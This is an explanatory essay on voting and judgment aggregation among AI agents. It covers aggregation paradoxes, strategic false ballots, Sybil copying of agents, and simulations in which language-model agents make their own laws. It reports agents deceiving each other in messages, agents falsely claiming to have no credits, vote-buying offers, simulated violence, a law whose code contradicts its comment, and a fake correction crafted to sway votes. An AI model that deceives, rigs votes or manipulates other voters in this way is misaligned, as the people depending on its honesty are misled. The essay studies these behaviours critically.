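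Another approach is to choose the consistent result that is closest to the individual judgments. The distance between two sets of judgments is the number of statements on which they differ, and the method looks for the lowest total distance to all the robots. For the original three robots, the totals are:

| Possible result | Distance to pharmacy | Distance to laboratory | Distance to maternity | Total |
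|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-yes-yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes-no-no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No-yes-no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No-no-no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three results tie, and one of them allows recording, so the hospital would need a tie-breaking rule to decide whether recording is allowed. The method does better with the nine robots above. Yes-no-no and no-yes-no tie for the lowest total with 10, while no-no-no has 11 and yes-yes-yes has 16. Both tied results forbid recording and differ only in which condition fails.

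This method's result also depends on how the list of statements is written. If the three robots also voted on "robots may switch their cameras on", which here means the same as the permission, yes-yes-yes would have a total of 6 and the other two leading results would each have 5. Stating the conclusion twice would tip the decision against recording.

The hospital could also fix an order of priority, in which earlier decisions limit later ones. If the robots first decide whether recording is permitted, they conclude that it is not. If they next decide whether safety requires footage, they conclude that it does. Under the policy, they must then conclude that patients have not consented, although two of the three robots judged that they had. If they decided on consent second instead, they would conclude that patients had consented but that safety did not require footage. If they decided on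 both conditions before the permission, they would allow recording. Someone has to choose the order, and the choice might be justified if one question should take precedence.

Camps and colleagues propose a method that can leave a question open. It starts with the share of robots that accept each statement and the share that accept its negation. It then raises these shares as needed until every conclusion has at least as much support as the weakest of the statements that together imply it. The group then accepts a statement if its support exceeds that of its negation.

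For the three robots, support for each condition is two-thirds, so support for the permission rises from one-third to two-thirds, equal to the support for rejecting it. Each condition also ends up with the same support as its negation, so the method leaves all three questions undecided. For the nine robots, support for the permission rises to five-ninths, while support for rejecting it is eight-ninths. The group therefore forbids recording and leaves open which condition fails, which seems to describe those robots' views fairly.

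This method treats all robots alike, adopts any unanimous judgment, and follows the majority whenever the majority's judgments are consistent with one another. To do this, it drops the requirement that the result on each statement depend only on the votes about that statement. The hospital would also need a default for undecided questions, such as not recording until the robots decide.

Minimising distance also works for rankings, where it always finds at least one consistent group ranking. Camps and colleagues note that their method, applied to rankings, is essentially the Schulze rule, and it too avoids cycles. But the hospital's three rankings are perfectly balanced, so minimising distance produces a three-way tie between them, and Camps and colleagues' method leaves every comparison undecided.

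Another remedy for cycles is to restrict the preferences that robots may have. As the corridor speed limit showed, majority voting works well when preferences are single-peaked. But Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's three rankings are not single-peaked however we arrange the options. For three options to be single-peaked, the middle one must be nobody's last choice, but here each option is somebody's last choice. To use this remedy, the hospital would have to reject a ranking that a department sincerely holds. Maternity's ranking was unusual because the department cared about late deliveries as well as privacy, and that is not a good reason to ignore it.

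### How often the paradoxes occur

If three robots each picked at random from the six possible rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) would produce a cycle. If they each picked at random from the four consistent judgments in the camera dilemma, 6 of the 64 combinations (about 9.4%) would produce the paradox. Real departments don't form their views at random, so these figures are only a rough starting point.

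*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) analyses a wider range of cases. Its model allows agents to have different and related underlying views, but treats the random variation around those views as independent. Liu and Xia prove that, under mild assumptions, the likelihood of the paradox either is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not approach zero. The outcome depends on how the agents tend to judge and on how the conclusion is derived from the conditions.

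The table applies three of their distributions to the camera dilemma. The figures for three robots come from a direct calculation that assumes each robot judges independently.

| Chance of judging yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no on the two conditions | Paradox with three robots | Paradox in very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 9.4% | Approaches 25% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4.2% | Approaches 0% |
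| 32%, 32%, 32%, 4% | 19.7% | Approaches 100% |

In the last row, about 64% of a large group accept each condition but only 32% accept the permission, so adding robots makes the contradiction almost certain. In the middle row, a clear majority accepts each condition and the permission, so the contradiction eventually disappears as robots are added. But results for large groups can mislead a hospital with a small fleet. In the middle row, the chance of a contradiction is about 6% with nine robots, which is higher than with three.

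Evidence from real decisions is scarce because, as Liu and Xia explain, the classic applications, such as court cases, are infrequent and sensitive. They tested their theorem on simulated votes. They also assume that judgments vary independently, which is a poor fit for copies of one language model. Copies that all give the same consistent judgments can't produce any of these paradoxes. A hospital could avoid contradictions by using identical robots, but it would lose the independent judgments that make voting useful.

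### How hard the methods are to compute

A computer can easily count majorities, or take votes on the conditions and work out what follows, but minimising distance is much harder. Endriss and colleagues show that even the question of whether some consistent result has a total distance of at most K belongs to NP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may have no quick way to find one. To find the lowest total, their procedure repeats this question for different values of K, halving the range each time. They prove that the full problem is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to a small number of NP questions.

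These results describe how the difficulty grows in the worst case. A program can easily try every combination of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, but sixty questions have more than a billion billion combinations. The hospital would then need a more efficient search or a less demanding method.

It would be useful to check, before anyone votes on a list of norms, whether consistent ballots could produce a contradictory result. Endriss and colleagues find that in the worst case this check is typically even harder than an NP-complete problem, which is among the hardest in NP. They also prove that when the group votes on the conditions first, working out whether an agent could gain by reporting false judgments is NP-complete. They warn against relying on this difficulty to prevent false reporting, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in the cases that a dishonest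 agent actually faces.

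## Can an agent or its operator rig the vote?

So far, the agents have reported their preferences and judgments honestly. An agent may instead cast a false ballot to get a result it prefers, which social choice theorists call manipulation. People can also rig a vote without any agent lying, by choosing the order of the votes, adding options or adding voters.

### False ballots

Suppose the hospital adds a fourth camera option, D, under which robots record only when a staff member asks. The three robots use the Borda rule, so each ballot gives its options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first place to last. The pharmacy robot ranks the options A-B-C-D, and the laboratory and maternity robots both rank them B-A-C-D.

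| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three robots vote honestly | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Pharmacy reports A-C-D-B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| The other two also report B-C-D-A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If all the robots vote honestly, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the pharmacy robot moves B to the bottom of its ballot, A wins by 7 to 6, although two of the three robots prefer B. Option D makes this possible, even though every robot truly ranks it last, because it lets the pharmacy robot push B down one more place. Without D, the same trick would produce only a tie.

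The other two robots could retaliate by moving A to the bottom of their ballots. B and C would then tie, and the hospital might end up with no cameras, which all three robots like less than either A or B.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot if it meets all of these conditions, which Wagman and Conitzer (2008) set out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*:

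- There are at least three options, and for each option some set of ballots would make it win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The ballots determine the winner, with no element of chance.
- No voter is a dictator.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

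Condorcet's cycle shows why the theorem applies to Condorcet methods too. In the last section's example, the pharmacy ranked A-B-C, the laboratory B-C-A and maternity C-A-B. Suppose a tie-breaking rule picks A, which the laboratory ranks last. If the laboratory robot reports C-B-A instead, C beats both A and B by two votes to one and wins, which the laboratory prefers to A winning. If the tie-breaking rule picked B or C, the robot that ranked the winner last could gain in the same way.

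### Which rules are easiest to exploit

The theorem doesn't establish how often a false ballot gets a voter a better result than an honest one, or how hard such a ballot is to find. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to find such ballots under eight voting methods. Each network chose the ballot of one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. It was given how much that voter valued each option, but only partial information about the other ballots, such as how many ranked each option first.

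Borda was highly manipulable. Networks learned to exploit it even when they knew only which option would win each head-to-head contest, and smaller networks could do this with Borda than with some of the other methods. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates an option with the fewest first-place votes, was much more resistant. A voter with full information could gain quite a lot by exploiting it, but the networks usually failed to learn how.

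Two Condorcet methods, Minimax and Split Cycle, resisted manipulation best overall. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle resolves each cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority. In simulations that placed voters and options on a two-dimensional map, where voters preferred nearby options, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either method. An odd number of voters also made some methods harder to manipulate, because a single ballot has more influence when two options are tied.

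These results favour Minimax or Split Cycle over Borda for a hospital with nine robots, but they cover only one dishonest voter at a time. Also, an agent that knows all the other ballots needs no training to find its own best ballot. Four options have only 24 possible rankings, so a short program can try them all.

### Do language models vote strategically?

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* uses this kind of program to test language models. The model receives its true ranking of three to five options, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. The program then tries every ballot the model could cast. A false ballot counts as a profitable manipulation only if its winner is higher in the model's true ranking than the winner under honest voting.

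In exactly half of the benchmark's 600 elections, a model can gain by voting falsely. The other half test whether it votes falsely when it has nothing to gain. Random ballots succeed in 22% of the elections where a false vote can help, so a model would have to beat that rate to show any skill. The design includes four models and four kinds of instruction, including one that stresses honesty and one that asks for the best possible winner. But the paper reports no results for language models, and none appear to have been published since.

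The closest evidence comes from matching markets, which assign pupils to schools or workers to employers according to the preferences they report. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But the agents' truthfulness didn't closely follow their incentives. One strategy-proof mechanism, in which no agent can gain by lying, did not always produce more truthful reports than a mechanism that can reward lying. The agents may have reported truthfully by default rather than by calculating what would benefit them. If so, a different instruction from an operator could change their behaviour.

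Language models also deceive one another in messages without being told to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, found deception in about 29% of the messages between GPT-5.4 agents that were gathering resources with fully aligned goals. The rate was about 22% when the agents were competing. In simulated art auctions, *Do Language Models Deceive?* found deceptive tactics, such as pretending not to be interested, in 44% of competitive interactions. Misleading a rival in conversation takes different skills from working out which false ranking will change a Borda winner, so we can't predict from these rates how often agents would cast false ballots.

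### Choosing the order of votes and adding options

The person who runs the vote may be able to rig it without false ballots, by choosing the order in which options are compared. Suppose the robots whose preferences form a cycle vote on two options, and the winner then faces the third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the option left until last always wins. If the person running the vote wants the robots to record everywhere (option A), they can hold the vote between B and C first. B wins that vote and then loses to A.

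With four options, the chair can even get a result that every voter likes less than one particular alternative. Suppose all three robots rank D immediately below A, so the pharmacy ranks A-D-B-C, the laboratory B-C-A-D and maternity C-A-D-B. The chair starts with A against C, and C wins. B then beats C, and D beats B. The hospital adopts D, although all three robots prefer A to D.

Agents can sometimes counter the chair's choice of voting order by voting against their own preferences. Suppose the chair of the three-option vote puts A against B first, so that C will win. The pharmacy robot prefers A to B and ranks C last. If it votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds. A better defence is to collect complete rankings and compare all the pairs at once. The voting order then makes no difference, although the hospital still needs a fair way to resolve cycles.

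Anyone who can propose norms can also change the result by adding a near-copy of an existing option. In the earlier election with nine robots, B won under the Borda rule with 11 points, while A and C had 8 each. Suppose the pharmacy proposes another option, A2, under which robots record everywhere and beep while recording. If every robot ranks A2 immediately below A, then A wins with 17 points to B's 16. This happens because the four pharmacy robots now rank two options above B, which widens A's lead on their ballots.

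Under plurality, a near-copy of an option can take votes from the original and make it lose. A won the plurality vote with four votes to C's three and B's two. If maternity proposes recording everywhere except the chapel, and two of the four pharmacy robots prefer that version, A drops to two votes and C wins. Language-model agents can write dozens of variants in seconds, so a hospital that lets them propose norms should limit or merge similar proposals.

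A Condorcet method would still choose B after either change, because B beats every version of A by five votes to four. But merging proposals gives some control over the agenda to whoever decides that two norms are nearly the same. An exemption for the chapel might look trivial to the pharmacy but matter a great deal to the people who pray in the chapel.

### Adding voters

An operator can also copy an agent and have every copy vote. This is one form of Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one party could pose as many independent agents to carry out a coordinated strategy. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how, in systems where a group of agents must approve an action, an attacker could create enough agents to approve malicious proposals.

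Copying an agent can rig even a majority vote between two options, which is strategy-proof when each agent has one vote. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a vote in which one agent prefers A and two prefer B. If the first agent creates two false identities, A wins by three votes to two. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can ever gain by using extra identities.

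Some voting rules give robots no reason to create extra copies of themselves to vote, but these rules are hardly useful. For two options, the best such rule that treats the options alike adopts an option if all the votes are for it and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose a robot prefers A. If the other robots all vote for A, its vote isn't needed. If they are divided, the coin toss will happen whatever it does. If they all vote for B, one honest vote forces a coin toss, and further votes add nothing. Copies therefore don't help, but 100 robots that prefer A have no more influence than one robot that prefers B. With more than two options, the best such rule is even less responsive to votes, because it picks two options at random and applies the same procedure to them.

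*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that a weaker requirement causes much the same problem. The paper considers only extra votes that are identical to the voter's own, and it also requires that no voter ever does better by not voting. Suppose someone adds a copy of a robot's ballot. The copy can't improve the result for that robot, because the rule is false-name-proof, and it can't make the result worse, because voting must never hurt a voter with those preferences. The result therefore stays the same, so the rule has to ignore how many robots cast each ballot.

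A rule that ignores how many robots prefer each option and doesn't use chance can't treat all options alike. If some robots prefer A and others prefer B, it must choose the same option whatever the split. For example, it could keep the existing norm unless every robot wants to change it.

The results for norm sets are slightly better if preferences are separable, meaning that a robot's view of one norm doesn't depend on which others are in force. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work which found that if a rule is strategy-proof and false-name-proof, and every possible set can win, then each norm must pass either with a single vote in favour or only with a unanimous vote. A single-vote threshold is dangerous for a norm that permits filming patients, because one robot could pass it, while unanimity lets one robot block a useful safety rule.

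But norms often aren't separable, as the collision-reporting rule showed. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when voters can have any preferences over norm sets, no voting rule can meet their two conditions and also allow any set to win, treat all norms alike and use only each voter's favourite set.

### Defences against false ballots

Each common defence gives up one of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite conditions or makes false ballots harder to use. When the vote is on a number, the hospital can use the median, which is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. In the vote on a corridor speed limit, the pharmacy robots' ideal of 1.6 metres per second was already above the median of 1.0, so exaggerating didn't help them, and asking for a lower limit could only have lowered the median. Copying defeats this defence too, because two more pharmacy robots would raise the median to 1.6.

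Another option is to draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. A robot then gains nothing by lying, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn. But in the election with nine robots, recording everywhere would have a four in nine chance of winning even though five robots rank it last, which would be hard to justify to a patient. An operator could also rig the vote by copying robots, since two more pharmacy robots would raise that chance to six in eleven.

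The hospital could also ask the robots only which options they object to and adopt the one with the fewest objections. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies this method for a series of decisions in which each agent wants as few outcomes it objects to as possible. No single agent can gain by lying, but a group can, for example by reporting false objections to help each other. The method may also treat a large minority badly. If five robots always object to one option and four always object to the other, the five get their way every time. Choosing results that protect the worst-off agent would avoid this, but a single agent could then sometimes gain by lying.

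Computational hardness is an unreliable defence against false ballots, as it is against false judgments. Elkind and colleagues show that finding a successful group manipulation is computationally hard in general. Holliday and colleagues also tested Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. Working out how to make a chosen option win under this method is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but their networks still learned to manipulate it to the manipulator's benefit in two of the three kinds of simulated election.

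Secret ballots make it harder for a voter to work out which dishonest vote would help it, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* suggests that anonymous voting can also reduce collusion and coercion. But discussion or an opinion poll before the vote can reveal enough to make lying useful. Under instant runoff, networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly gained 30–40% as much as a voter with full information could. The same information barely helped under Minimax and Split Cycle. Secrecy may also fail if the robots all run on the same model, because an operator could predict another department's vote by giving that department's instructions to a copy of the model.

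### Defences against copied voters

Verifying voters' identities is the most direct defence against copying. Conitzer and Yokoo note that people dislike giving out identifying information, and that tests designed to tell humans from computers still let a person register several identities by hand. Those tests don't help when the legitimate voters are programs. Checking every voter may be unnecessary. *Limited Verification of Identities* (Conitzer, 2007) examines when it is enough to check whether some of the ballots came from different agents and discard duplicates. A hospital can easily keep a list of its own robots, but an open market of agents from many companies would need someone all the companies trust to issue identities.

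A voting system could also charge for extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer assume that the first vote is free, each additional vote costs c, and getting the preferred option is worth 1. If both options have votes, their rule picks the leader with probability ½ + c × the lead, up to 1. With c at 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to four wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by five to two wins 95% of the time. An extra vote can raise an option's chance by at most 0.15, so it is never worth more than it costs. As the number of voters grows, the rule becomes almost certain to pick the majority's choice, because close results become rarer.

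The rule fails if voters share the benefits of cheating, as several robots from one department might. Suppose two robots prefer A and two prefer B. If the first two each buy one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, and each of them gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also derive a rule that resists groups that cheat together, but under it an option that leads five votes to four wins only about 54% of the time. If copying an agent costs almost nothing, even the original rule comes close to tossing a coin whenever the vote is not unanimous. The hospital could raise the cost with a fee or deposit, but a rich department could afford more votes than a poor one.

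The hospital could instead give each principal one vote, however many agents it has. In the election with nine robots, the pharmacy, maternity and the laboratory would then have one ballot each, and B would win under both the Borda and Condorcet methods. But someone has to decide who counts as a principal, and the pharmacy might try to gain a second vote by splitting into day and night departments. Equal votes may also be unfair if one department serves ten times as many patients as another.

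Even if each principal gets only one vote, those votes may rest on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates agents whose reports all derive from a single piece of evidence. Counting the reports instead of the independent sources behind them can lead to large errors in a group's confidence. The simulation has this dependence built in, so it can't show how often real agents make the mistake. But robots from three departments could easily each vote for cameras after reading the same inaccurate theft report.

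The defence also doesn't stop a contractor who maintains all three robots from changing how they vote. Each department would still have one ballot, and the count would look normal. To catch this, each department would need to see its own robot's ballot and compare it with the robot's instructions. That would weaken the protection secret ballots give against bribery, because a department could then prove to the pharmacy that its robot had voted as agreed.

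## What happens when agents write and vote on their own rules?

Most of the language-model agents described so far chose among options they were given, and the result didn't affect them. In other experiments, agents draft their own rules, vote on them and live under the ones that pass. These experiments differ most in how much a passed rule can do.

### Rules that agents can ignore

In the simplest design, a rule is only text. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave groups of agents legal dilemmas about AI. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent earned 10 points if its rule won. If the vote was tied or every agent voted for itself, each earned 5.

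Agents voted for their own proposals more often in groups of copies of the same model than in mixed groups. In groups of five copies, Llama 2 voted for itself in 87% of rounds, whereas no model did so in more than 44% of rounds in groups of ten different models. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces self-voting. But the groups also differed in size, and the scoring makes self-voting hard to interpret, because five copies that all vote for themselves earn 25 points in total, while a clear winner earns 10 and the others get nothing. In the mixed groups, a rule's chance of winning depended heavily on which model wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each, and 30 rounds ended undecided.

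Agents hold elections in *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), but according to Rehm, no program carries out the results, just as none carries out the rules in *NomicLaw*.

*Project Sid* (2024), a simulation by the company Altera in the video game Minecraft, tested something closer to a working law. Every two minutes, 25 agents had to put 20% of their possessions into a shared chest. An "election manager" agent turned their comments on the tax into amendments, and the 25 agents voted on these halfway through a 20-minute run. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxation.

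Before the vote, the agents paid about 20%, as the law required, whatever the campaigners told them. Afterwards they followed the new law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and the agents paid about 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed regardless of the comments, payments stayed the same, so the campaigners changed behaviour by changing the law. There were only four runs per condition, but the result is a reason not to treat such a vote as the independent opinion of 25 agents, since three campaigners set its direction.

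### Laws that run as programs

The Minecraft agents paid their taxes themselves, so they could have ignored the new rate. In Rehm's system, GovSim-SelfGovern, a law is a short program that runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. The system extends GovSim, an earlier game in which language-model agents share a fishery that can collapse if they overfish it.

Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 tons a round and can draw on its savings if it catches less. If it still falls short, it starves and leaves the game for good. The game lasts 12 rounds.

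After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings, spend from a common treasury or remove an agent from the game. The system first tests each law in a sandbox, a copy of the game where mistakes do no damage, and gives the author two chances to fix any faults. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. A simple majority passes it.

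Rehm tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4), Qwen 3.5 (122B and Flash) and GPT-5.4 (Mini and Nano). All five agents in a group ran on the same model. Each of the eight models played five games per condition, so each percentage below covers 40 games.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Fish it can supply per round (five agents need 35) | Groups that survived without self-rule | Groups that survived with self-rule |
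|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the tight setting, all five agents can live if they save enough of the early surplus. In the fatal setting, fishing can't feed all five for 12 rounds, and the shrunken lake supports four. A group "survived" if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a group that exiles four of its five members also counts as having survived.

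When fish are plentiful, self-rule seems to help. If it made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, so the result is only suggestive. Nearly half of the overall gain of nine successes also came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups went from no successes in five games to four. Mistral Small 4 groups fell from three successes to one.

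In the fatal setting, self-rule hardly helped. The one group that survived, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so by passing a law that expelled four of its five members, including the law's author. The law passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favor came from agents it expelled. A comment in the law's code described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so the agent that stayed was apparently the first on the program's list. Voters saw the summary and the preview but not the code.

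### Proposing exile and voting it down

Across the three settings, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. About 35% of catch limits and 23% of welfare laws passed. Exile laws whose preview named the agents to be removed accounted for 366 proposals (17%), but only 6 of them passed.

Most exile laws in the fatal setting would have removed two or more agents at once. Agents voted for these laws 6% of the time when they were among those to be removed and 18% of the time when they weren't. Nearly all exile laws picked their targets by a criterion, such as a low catch, so an agent could learn from the preview that its own law would exile it. Without extended reasoning, agents backed their own exile laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only others and 19% of the time when it listed them.

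Rehm concludes that groups fail because they won't pass the laws that would save them, even though they can write them. This explanation fits the two GPT-5.4 models less well. They proposed no exile laws in the ordinary fatal setting, so their groups can't have died from voting such laws down. Self-rule didn't stop overfishing there either. Groups caught more than the lake could replace in 58% of rounds with self-rule and 54% without it.

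Acting early may also matter. All seven groups whose first removal came in the first three rounds survived, compared with one of six whose first removal came at round 6 or later. But as Rehm acknowledges, groups healthy enough to pass laws early might have survived anyway.

### What the ballot shows

The preview runs a law on the current state of the game. If a law expels someone only when stocks fall below a certain level, and stocks are still above it, the preview lists no removal. Exile laws whose preview listed no removal passed 7.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the preview showed who would be removed.

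To find out whether the preview caused the difference, Rehm took a conservation law that had passed in this way and made two versions. One expelled an agent immediately. The other would do so only if stocks fell to 10 tons. Only 8.3% of votes favoured the first version, while 54.7% favoured the second. (The paper describes these as rates at which the law "passes", but they are shares of individual votes, with no group decision.)

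Control versions of the law raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. These got 60.1% when they took effect immediately and 63.0% when deferred. An immediate law therefore got about 52 percentage points less when it expelled an agent instead of helping it, while a deferred law got only about 8 points less.

The voters didn't simply miss the removal. The summary already mentioned it, and two-thirds of those who saw the summary of the deferred law brought it up when explaining their votes. Replacing the summary with the full program lowered support for both versions, to 4.2% and 35.4%, but left a large gap. A follow-up experiment separated the effect of delay from the effect of seeing a name:

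| Votes in favour | Removal now | Removal if stocks fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot doesn't name the agent | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Deferring a removal affected support more than naming the agent to be removed. Naming the agent mattered mostly when that agent was the voter. In that case it cut support for a deferred removal from 54% to 15%, compared with a drop from 56% to 51% when the agent was someone else.

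A voter can reasonably prefer a rule that may never take effect to one that expels somebody today, but this can't fully explain the pattern. When fish were plentiful and stocks were least likely to run out, the deferred law still did 23 points worse if it expelled an agent than if it helped the agent. Under fatal scarcity, when the clause was most likely to take effect, the law that expelled the agent did no worse than the one that helped.

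The hospital robots might likewise reject a proposal to withdraw the maternity robot but accept one to withdraw any robot that misses ten deliveries, even if the maternity robot has already missed nine. A preview can also miss ordinary mistakes. One Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to top up poor agents' savings, but the program didn't take the money out of the treasury. The program passed its test because nobody needed a top-up at the time. Whenever an agent did need one, the system would cancel the payment.

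The wording of voters' instructions can affect their votes as much as the preview does. In a separate test with 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept a simple removal law fixed and added short notes to the instructions. Under fatal scarcity, voters accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The note praising sacrifice also endorsed exile and promised that the sacrifice would be rewarded, so the 91% figure probably overstates the effect of an appeal to community spirit alone.

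Another note required due process, meaning a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%. Telling voters that the removed agent would die lowered support only to 39.6%. Under every note, voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, so an agent's stated concern is a poor guide to how it will vote.

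Someone could exploit this sensitivity. Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve removing an agent even though fish were plentiful. A fake official correction worked. It falsely claimed that there was a deadly shortage, that the agent had agreed to go, and that it would get support afterwards. Votes in favour rose from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40. Here each voter casts one honest ballot based on false information, unlike in the rigging with false ballots and extra voters discussed earlier.

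### More reasoning, a dictator or a treasury

Rehm also tried three changes in the fatal setting, where one group in 40 had survived under ordinary self-rule.

The first was extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Eleven of the 40 groups now survived. They passed 62% of their proposals, up from 24%, and passed many more exile laws. All 11 successes involved removing members. Groups that lasted all 12 rounds, including some where agents starved, ended with about two members on average, although the lake could feed four.

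The second change was a treasury that started with 100 units of food, though the agents still had to pass a law before anyone could use it. Again 11 groups survived, but this time ten of them kept all five members, and exile proposals fell from 147 to 49. The successes came from only three of the eight models, so the reserve didn't help agents that failed to distribute it.

A headline survival rate of 27.5% therefore covers two very different outcomes. A person who cared about the agents, or about the people they worked for, would surely prefer the treasury. The comparison also suggests whoever sets up the system can sometimes avoid a terrible vote by providing a buffer in advance.

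The third change let one agent, the dictator, enact any valid law without a vote. All 32 exile laws that dictators proposed took effect, yet only six groups survived, which is not a statistically significant improvement. This is further evidence that ratification was only part of the problem. But dictators passed slightly fewer laws per game than majorities did (3.3 compared with 3.7), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.

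### Five societies over 15 days

A 12-round game leaves little time for rules to accumulate. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days. They work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that long simulations reveal things short tests miss.

Each town had ten agents with roles such as scientist, risk researcher and conflict mediator. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Any agent at the town hall could make a proposal, which needed 70% approval to pass. Proposals could amend the constitution, move credits, or create or delete an agent, and a separate administrator agent carried out those that passed. Every town began with the same rules, including bans on theft, violence, arson and deception.

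Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

| Town | Alive at the end, of 10 | Voting | Articles added to the constitution | Thefts, assaults and arson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5.3% of actions |
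| Mixed | 3 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 | 237 in total |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 4.6% of actions |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Proposals but no votes | 0 | 0.4% of actions |

The Claude town's laws may not be the reason its agents committed no such crimes. In the mixed town, which added fewer than half as many articles to its constitution, the two Claude agents committed only 3 of the 237 offences. The model's own tendencies could explain both results. The Gemini town also kept adding to its constitution, but its crime count rose throughout the run. Akkil and colleagues note that counting new articles doesn't show whether agents obey them.

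The Claude agents' votes are also weak evidence of scrutiny. They were instructed to weigh each proposal and not vote for everything, yet 98% of their votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping.

The crime figures partly reflect how models handled a contradictory prompt. It told agents that they could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, but also that physical violence was criminal. The mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations. A model that punched people may have been following the suggestions to use violence instead of obeying the law against it.

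The Claude agents were not honest, either. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against their account balances and found 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent with unspent credits claimed to have none. The mixed town had 7 such cases, the Grok town 4 and the Gemini town 3. Agents in the surviving towns had more time to lie than the Grok agents did, but the result still shows that judging a group by the offences that are easiest to count can mislead. Agents also tried to trade votes. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, although the records confirm only two completed trades across all five towns.

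Proposals that passed didn't always take effect. As agents died in the mixed town, the others voted to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors wrote Lux a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. In a hospital, a robot might similarly rely on a safety rule that the records list as active but nobody has installed.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the surrounding population changes an agent's behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. The claim is plausible, but the Grok town lasted only four days, and its rate comes from a society that was collapsing. The evidence that Claude agents behave worse in the mixed town is three offences, all by one agent, in more than 8,000 actions by the two Claude agents there.

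The company ran each setup several times and reports the same broad pattern each time, but it publishes only one "representative" run per town. The table therefore can't show how much the numbers vary between runs, and Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is best. They also chose cheaper models, not each company's strongest.

### Rules written from outside

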